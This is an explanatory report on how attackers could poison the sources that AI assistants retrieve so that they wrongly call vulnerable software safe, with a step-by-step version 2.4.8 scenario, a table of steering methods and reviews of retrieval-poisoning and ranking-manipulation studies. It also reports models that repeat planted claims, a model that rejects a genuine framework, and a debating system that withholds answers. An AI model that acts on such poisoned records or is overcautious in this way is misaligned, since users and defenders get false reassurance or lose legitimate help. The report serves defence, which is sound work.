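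Results from different sites also differ in ways the requirements don't capture, so the researchers ran a second test, swapping only the source labels. GPT-5.6-Luna picked the same product 27 points more often under a favoured site's name, and Gemini 3.7 Flash picked it 38.5 points more often. For academic papers, the difference was about 14 points for both models. This is good evidence that the name itself affects current models, though less for papers than for shopping.

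A name may have a larger effect when a record has a gap. If a user asked for a low price and the results didn't list prices, the models' explanations for choosing a favoured shop sometimes cited its usually low prices. When Song and colleagues added the same price to both products, the favoured shop's share fell by between 2.8 and 28.3 points in all five models they tested. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price changed the share by about one point. An assistant's choice might rest on a similar assumption about a well-known database whose record leaves the affected range empty.

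Training may be part of the cause. The researchers trained three small models on product choices in which an invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then picked that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where both products were equally good. Training on evenly split data brought an existing preference for Amazon close to 50%.

Neither study involved a conflict over a fact. Choosing a hotel is partly a matter of taste, but when two records give different fixed versions for the same release line, only one can be right. A model may rely less on names when it can compare the evidence, though vulnerability records often give a version number without any explanation.

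### The nearest test on CVE data

The closest test is of CRVA-TGRAG, which Zhou and colleagues built to handle older and newer texts of the same CVE record. They used only official data to avoid conflicts between sources, so their results can't show whether a model follows the vendor, NVD or GitHub.

Zhou and colleagues trained two small models to prefer newer text. Without a search, these models scored only 0.26 and 0.24 for correctness, no better than most of the untrained models in the comparison. With the improved search, they kept closer to the retrieved text than an untrained GPT-4o-mini did. The training may explain this difference, but the choice of model could too, since the researchers didn't test the two small models with the search but without the training.

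## Whether an attacker can steer the choice

An attacker who wants a company to keep running vulnerable software might not have to touch the software. It could be enough to influence which record the company's assistant relies on. The argument that this is possible has five premises:

1. Honest records of the same flaw already differ, so a false value doesn't stand out.
2. The attacker can find a divergent record or place a new one.
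3. The attacker can get that record in front of the assistant.
4. The model will adopt the record's value.
5. Someone will act on the answer.

All five have to hold in the same case. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers plant a false advisory beside true ones and measure an assistant's answers, and no documented attack of this kind. The before-and-after pairs collected by Zhou and colleagues come closest, but those conflicts arose from ordinary updates. The evidence that an attacker could steer the choice therefore comes from separate studies, most of them about products or general knowledge.

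### Three ways to steer an answer

An attacker could promote an honest error that already exists, add a new false copy, or crowd out the correct record.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What a defender could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Promote an honest error | A genuine record that wrongly clears the version the target runs, and a way to make it more prominent | Unusual promotion, but no forged text |
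| Add a false copy | Somewhere to publish, and a way to get the page retrieved | A value that no original record supports |
| Crowd out the correct record | Enough documents to fill the few places in the search results that the model reads | Many similar documents about one flaw |

Promotion is the hardest to detect because every document involved is authentic. It also gives attackers the fewest opportunities. The attacker has to find a flaw that some record lists as fixed in too early a version, and a target running one of the releases on which the records disagree. The attack stops working when the database corrects its record.

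Crowding out doesn't always require false statements either. An attacker could use pages that accurately quote a mistaken record, or truthful pages that discuss the flaw without giving version numbers. None of these pages would contain a forgery, though a large number appearing at once might look suspicious.

### How version 2.4.8 could come out as safe

In the invented example, the vendor and NVD list 2.4.9 as the fixed version, while GitHub lists 2.4.7 and OSV copies GitHub. Suppose the vendor is right. An attacker could then get a wrong answer about 2.4.8 without publishing anything untrue:

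1. The attacker checks the code of 2.4.8, finds the flaw still there, and concludes that GitHub's record is wrong.
2. The attacker publishes a short summary that accurately reports what GitHub's advisory lists.
3. A user asks an assistant whether 2.4.8 is affected. The search passes three results to the model: the summary, GitHub's advisory and OSV's copy. The vendor's advisory and NVD's entry rank fourth and fifth.
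4. The model reads 2.4.7 three times and never reads 2.4.9. Since 2.4.8 is a later release than 2.4.7, it answers "not affected".
5. The user stays on 2.4.8.

The model's reasoning is sound, given what it has read. Without the summary, the vendor's advisory would have ranked third and the model would have seen the conflict, though it might still have chosen 2.4.7. The attacker adds only one accurate page, which promotes GitHub's error and pushes out the vendor's record.

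The same answer could occur with no attacker at all, if the search happened to rank the records this way.

### How well a false value would blend in

A low severity score planted by an attacker would attract little attention, because independently written scores differ more often than they agree. But a low score usually affects when a company patches, and may not stop it from patching.

Accidental errors provide less cover for a false version range. The best-measured errors are ranges that start too early, which make safe releases look vulnerable. An attacker who wants people to stay on a vulnerable release needs a range that ends too early, and nobody has a good estimate of how common that error is. If four records list 2.4.9 as the fixed version and a fifth lists 2.4.7, a simple comparison will expose the discrepancy. A false value is hardest to spot where legitimate records already disagree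 about the fixed version.

The wording of a false record probably won't reveal that it is false. *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT received 100 real and 100 fake CVE numbers and wrote plausible advisories for 96% of the real ones and 97% of the fake ones. Convincing text is therefore easy to produce, and a model that answers from memory is unreliable at identifying whether a CVE number exists. People may not do much better. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which readers, whatever their background, couldn't distinguish machine-written threat reports from real ones.

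A very new flaw may have only one record. A false value then needs no cover, because there is nothing to compare it with.

### Invented flaws in the official databases

In July 2026, invented vulnerabilities entered the official databases with little resistance. A new GitHub repository published 55 advisories, many about SQLite, a widely used database engine. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), a report for the security company JFrog, concludes that 54 of the 55 were fabricated. The other described a real bug, but with unverified details.

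JFrog's researchers examined six of the SQLite entries. They compared the claims with the source code, compiled the official releases in isolated containers, and ran each advisory's demonstration attack with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked. One advisory placed the flaw in a function that the named release didn't contain. Another cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. A third listed version 3.51.3 as the fix, although that release didn't change the file in question.

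The six entries still had high or critical scores, from 7.5 to 9.8. Red Hat first scored one of them, CVE-2026-51302, at the maximum of 10, then lowered it to 7.6 by the next day. JFrog's evidence that entries reached the US government's database is clearest for the six it examined. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) notes only that some of the batch had already appeared on the CVE programme's site, although *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) gives the impression that all 54 reached the government database.

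Berger blames MITRE's public submission form, which doesn't verify the sender's identity, and a process that never requires anyone to reproduce the bug. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, adds that most CNAs that assign numbers for other people's software trust the requester and often lack the money or equipment to check. Hipp (2026), a SQLite developer, says in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE didn't contact the SQLite developers.

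Hipp warned users on 29 July, and according to Coopersmith, MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July. An attacker relying on such an entry would have had only a few days to use it, although copies elsewhere could last longer.

The episode supports the second premise less than it first appears to. Inventing a flaw is easier than changing the fixed version listed for a real one, which would require misleading the CNA that controls the base record, an NVD analyst, or GitHub's curators. A project that is its own CNA also controls the CVE numbers assigned to its software, so the SQLite entries would have been harder to publish if SQLite had been a CNA. Hipp looked into becoming one but decided that the procedure involved too much bureaucracy. The invented entries also raised false alarms, whereas the attacker in the 2.4.8 example wants a vulnerable version to look safe.

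JFrog lists four warning signs of a fabricated record: no confirmation from the vendor, no link to a code change, contradictory version data, and references to code that doesn't exist. Genuine records also often lack a link to a code change or contain contradictory version data. Only references to nonexistent code are close to decisive, and a false record could give a different fixed version without mentioning any code.

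An attacker who can use an honest error in a record does not need to plant a false one. An assistant that searches the open web also reads pages that never passed through an official database.

### Getting the record retrieved

The early experiments on poisoned collections made it easy for the assistant to retrieve the false texts. PoisonedRAG (2024) added five false texts for each question to a collection from which the assistant read five results, so the model could see only false texts. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, reports that the attack succeeded over 90% of the time and objects that a model that sees only false texts has no conflict to resolve.

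Korn's own experiment added one false passage per question to a collection of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. It used 921 questions for which the top ten results already included a correct source. False passages optimised for retrieval reached the results for almost every question, while plainly written ones reached them for about 61.5%. Korn treats the plain passages as a stand-in for ordinary errors such as outdated documents. If that comparison holds, mistaken records will often reach an assistant without an attacker's help, though Korn's plain passages did address the exact question.

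Coding assistants have a similar weakness. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) reports that one poisoned item per query was enough to make them produce vulnerable code, with poisoned items making up less than 0.7% of the collection.

In all these experiments, the researchers could write directly to the collection, which outsiders normally can't do with NVD's data or a company's private index. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied an attack that doesn't need this access. It targets research agents, which run many web searches and write a report. The researchers looked for public pages, such as Reddit threads, that the agents' searches kept returning. Their software then added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the search result for one such page, without changing the live web.

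The overall success rate is the product of two probabilities:

- P(report mentions the product) = P(altered page is returned) × P(mention, if the page is returned)

An agent called Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of the reports from those runs mentioned the invented product. Co-STORM therefore both retrieved the page and mentioned the product in about 30.7% of all runs. The three agents tested retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker's main obstacle is getting the page retrieved. In a separate test of 460 questions about medical supplements, a single altered page led the agent to recommend a fictitious compound about 10% of the time.

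Vulnerability questions may be much harder to target. Success depended on the topic, and for some topics with few recurring forum pages, searches almost never returned the altered page. A question that contains a CVE number will probably bring up database entries before discussion threads. The choice of product also matters a lot, since user-written pages made up 3 of 748 citations in OpenAI's Deep Research and 623 of 5,157 in Google's Gemini Deep Research. These counts exclude pages that either system read but didn't cite, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with CVE questions.

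#### Moving a record up the list

Other researchers have tried to raise the rank of a document that a search has already found. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding text to product descriptions in 15 categories moved the chosen product to first place 80.3% of the time. The test covered GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

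Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, found much smaller effects. They compared 15 other methods on 729 items, using the same instructions and the same shuffled lists for each method. Their measure is:

- Gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (length of list − 1)

The six strongest styles of ordinary rewriting gained 0.079 to 0.125, or 0.7 to 1.1 places in a list of ten. Methods that used the ranking model's internal weights gained only 0.013 to 0.031, at most about a third of a place. A method that repeatedly queried the deployed system did best.

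Nimase and colleagues also found that changing only the evaluation script could alter a method's measured gain fivefold. They didn't test the method behind the 80.3% figure, but their finding is a good reason not to apply that figure to vulnerability records. Even so, a shift of one place in the ranking can be enough, since the vendor's advisory in the 2.4.8 example missed the cut-off by one place.

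A language model used as a filter could tell the effective edits from ordinary descriptions. But when the researchers set it to flag only 6% of unedited descriptions by mistake, several of the strongest editing methods kept most of their gain. If an attacker instead promotes GitHub's genuine advisory from outside, the advisory's text contains no edit for the filter to detect.

### Getting the model to adopt the value

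Once a false passage has reached the model, the assistant's design makes a large difference. Korn tested four systems that all used the same language model, GPT-5-mini. The table covers only questions that a system answered correctly before the false passage was added and for which it then retrieved that passage.

| System | Adopted a plain false passage | Adopted a passage designed to persuade |
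|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Several models debating, one per document | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| An agent that can search again | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| A program that reads whole articles piece by piece | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The last system typically had about 2,600 passages, while the others started with ten. It may have resisted the false passage because it compared the evidence better or because that passage was so heavily outnumbered. Korn couldn't separate the two. If outnumbering was the main protection, much of that protection would disappear for a new vulnerability, which rarely has dozens of independent records.

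Korn's questions were also about general knowledge, and GPT-5-mini may have known many of the answers from training. It would not know about a flaw published last week. Attacks could succeed more often with such a flaw, though nobody has tested this.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Their software, SearchGEO, replaced one or three of the top search results with false ones and checked whether the model recommended the attacker's product. Because the false results were always supplied to the model, the study measures only how often models act on them, not how often an attacker could get them retrieved.

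The attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. Averaged over the models, one false source posing as an authority succeeded in 14.2% of cases, three apparently independent sources in 24.8%, and three that cited one another in 37.2%. Success rose with the number of distinct sources, but repeating one source or changing its position in the results had no effect.

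GitHub and OSV look like two distinct sources, so their agreement could have the same effect without any forgery.

The zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't make it a safe choice for every task. Chen and colleagues also tested questions about add-ons for AI agents, where accepting a recommendation means running an install command. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several sources appeared to agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, rejecting OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases with no attack present. Such an assistant might dismiss a genuine advisory because it didn't recognise the publisher.

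The closest security test is by Jia and colleagues, who built a collection of about 300 excerpts from threat reports and news. In one scenario, a single false blog post called an internet domain harmless before any genuine report about the domain existed, and the assistant repeated the claim. Another scenario used ten false passages per question to crowd out known facts about hacking groups. For one of the five questions, the search returned only false passages. The researchers call these cases illustrative, and there are too few to calculate a success rate.

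The low rates for the best models are the main reason to doubt the fourth premise. But some of that resistance may be a response to unknown brands and promotional writing. A mistaken GitHub advisory comes from a well-known source and contains no promotional writing, so it would be much less likely to trigger this kind of resistance. The low rates are therefore better evidence that models resist false copies on unfamiliar websites than that they resist promoted honest errors.

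### Whether anyone acts on the answer

The evidence for the fifth premise is weak. Administrators already rely on published severity ratings, and an assistant's answer is even more convenient. Chen and colleagues argue that people who use search agents no longer inspect the search results themselves. We can't tell from either point how often someone skips an upgrade because an assistant said the installed version was safe.

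Many companies also run a scanner that matches their software against a database. If the scanner uses the vendor's or NVD's range, it will flag 2.4.8 whatever the assistant says. The wrong answer is most harmful when people rely on the assistant for the final decision, such as whether to dismiss the scanner's alert. Even then, the attacker must reach the unpatched program and exploit the flaw.

One advantage of false reassurance for the attacker is that the person only has to do nothing. A skipped upgrade usually leaves no record, unlike an unnecessary one, which appears in the change log. A successful attack would therefore be hard to document, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. People do try to manipulate AI answers in other fields. After a draft of their paper became public, Zhang and colleagues heard from several online communities that had found content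 intended to do this and had changed their moderation rules.

Software agents could act without human involvement. Berger warns that an agent might try to repair code described in an invented advisory and make needless changes. The concern is reasonable, but JFrog didn't test any agents on the invented SQLite entries.

### What four defences would stop

Direct lookup works mainly against the third premise. Collapsing copies, showing the conflict and taking the union of ranges work mainly against the fourth. The table compares these four defenses for each of the three ways of steering.

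| Defence | Promoted honest error | New false copy | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup in several databases | Retrieves the other records too | Stops it, unless a database contains the copy | Stops it |
| Collapsing copies | Removes the extra weight of repetition | Works if a program can recognise the copy | Frees places for other records |
| Showing the conflict | Works if a correct record is retrieved | Works if a correct record is retrieved | Doesn't help |
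| Union of ranges | Works if a correct record is retrieved | Works if a correct record is retrieved | Doesn't help |

#### Direct lookup

Looking up a flaw by its identifier makes the third premise false for most false copies, because a blog post can't appear in the results however well it ranks. Aliases then lead to other records of the same flaw. For instance, OSV's *PYSEC 2026 461* (2026) lists both a CVE number and a GHSA identifier. The lookup also helps with fake CVE numbers, because a database returns nothing for a number it doesn't contain, while a model answering from memory may make up an advisory.

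An assistant will still repeat an error in the database it chooses, so one that queries only GitHub will report 2.4.7 even without an attacker. Direct lookup would also have returned the invented SQLite entries during the days they were live.

#### Collapsing copies

Counting each original source once weakens the fourth premise. In the 2.4.8 example, the attacker's summary, GitHub's advisory and OSV's copy would become one entry. If the program merges them before applying the three-result limit, the vendor's advisory and NVD's entry fill the two freed places, and the model receives the conflicting records.

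If a program had treated the three SearchGEO sources that cited one another as a single source, the average success rate might have fallen from 37.2% towards the 14.2% for one false authority. This is a rough inference, because the two tests used different false texts. The program would have to detect that the sources were related, which is difficult when someone has rewritten the text. Collapsing copies also leaves the original value in place, so a model could still choose GitHub's 2.4.7 over the vendor's 2.4.9.

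#### Showing the conflict

When an assistant reports both values with their sources instead of silently adopting one, the user learns that 2.4.8 is in dispute and can decide to upgrade. The fourth premise is then false if the assistant has retrieved at least one correct record, and the fifth is less likely to hold.

Developers shouldn't expect models to point out contradictions without help. In Korn's test with the persuasive passage, an automated judge found that between 7.5% and 21.6% of answers, depending on the system, were correct and pointed out the contradiction. Only about half of the answers it put in this category belonged there, so the true range is probably about 4% to 10%. A program that compares the version fields before the model writes its answer would be more dependable.

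Too much caution is also a problem. The debating system in the same study failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even when the collection contained no false passages. Korn suspects that differences from the original design contributed to this. An attacker who can't get a false version accepted might settle for creating a dispute, if the user responds by postponing the upgrade until someone resolves it.

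#### Taking the union of ranges

Under the union rule, one independent record is enough to mark a release as affected, so adding another record can never shorten the list of affected releases. Once the vendor's range has put 2.4.8 on the list, records that give 2.4.7 as the fixed version can't remove it, however many there are. The union rule is the strongest of the four defences against false reassurance because it doesn't require the model to judge which source is right.

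It fails if the search returns no correct record, so it works best together with direct lookup. An attacker could also publish a false record that lists every release up to and including 2.4.9 as affected, which would leave the assistant with no safe version to recommend. At the costs assumed earlier, needless work on 100 programs is as expensive as leaving two vulnerable ones unpatched.

A developer can limit the union to records from the vendor, NVD and reviewed GitHub advisories. The attacker must then get the inflated range into one of those sources, which is harder than publishing a web page. This limit is not fully reliable, because the false claims in the SQLite entries did reach NVD. No union rule could have filtered them out, because there was no real flaw and so no correct record to compare them with.

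#### Ranking sources by credibility

Jia and colleagues propose ranking documents by how well the rest of the collection supports them, with adjustments for age and the author's earlier work. On a standard set of poisoned questions, this raised accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. When given the false blog post about the domain, the assistant answered that it didn't know.

The method gives a low score to a genuine first report of a vulnerability from an unknown researcher, just as it does to a false one, because both have little support. It also offers little protection when an attacker promotes an honest error in a reviewed GitHub advisory, because the advisory would normally count as credible. Blocking user-written pages is a cruder defence. Zhang and colleagues found that it stopped their attack but made the reports worse.

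Checking the code helps guard against false alarms as well as false reassurance. SUSE, a Linux distributor, told Hipp that it had run many of the SQLite advisories through Claude, which concluded that they were fabricated. A language model can therefore help expose false records, at least when they cite functions and line numbers it can look up. But each check takes time, and anyone who can generate advisories by the dozen can produce them much faster than defenders can check them.
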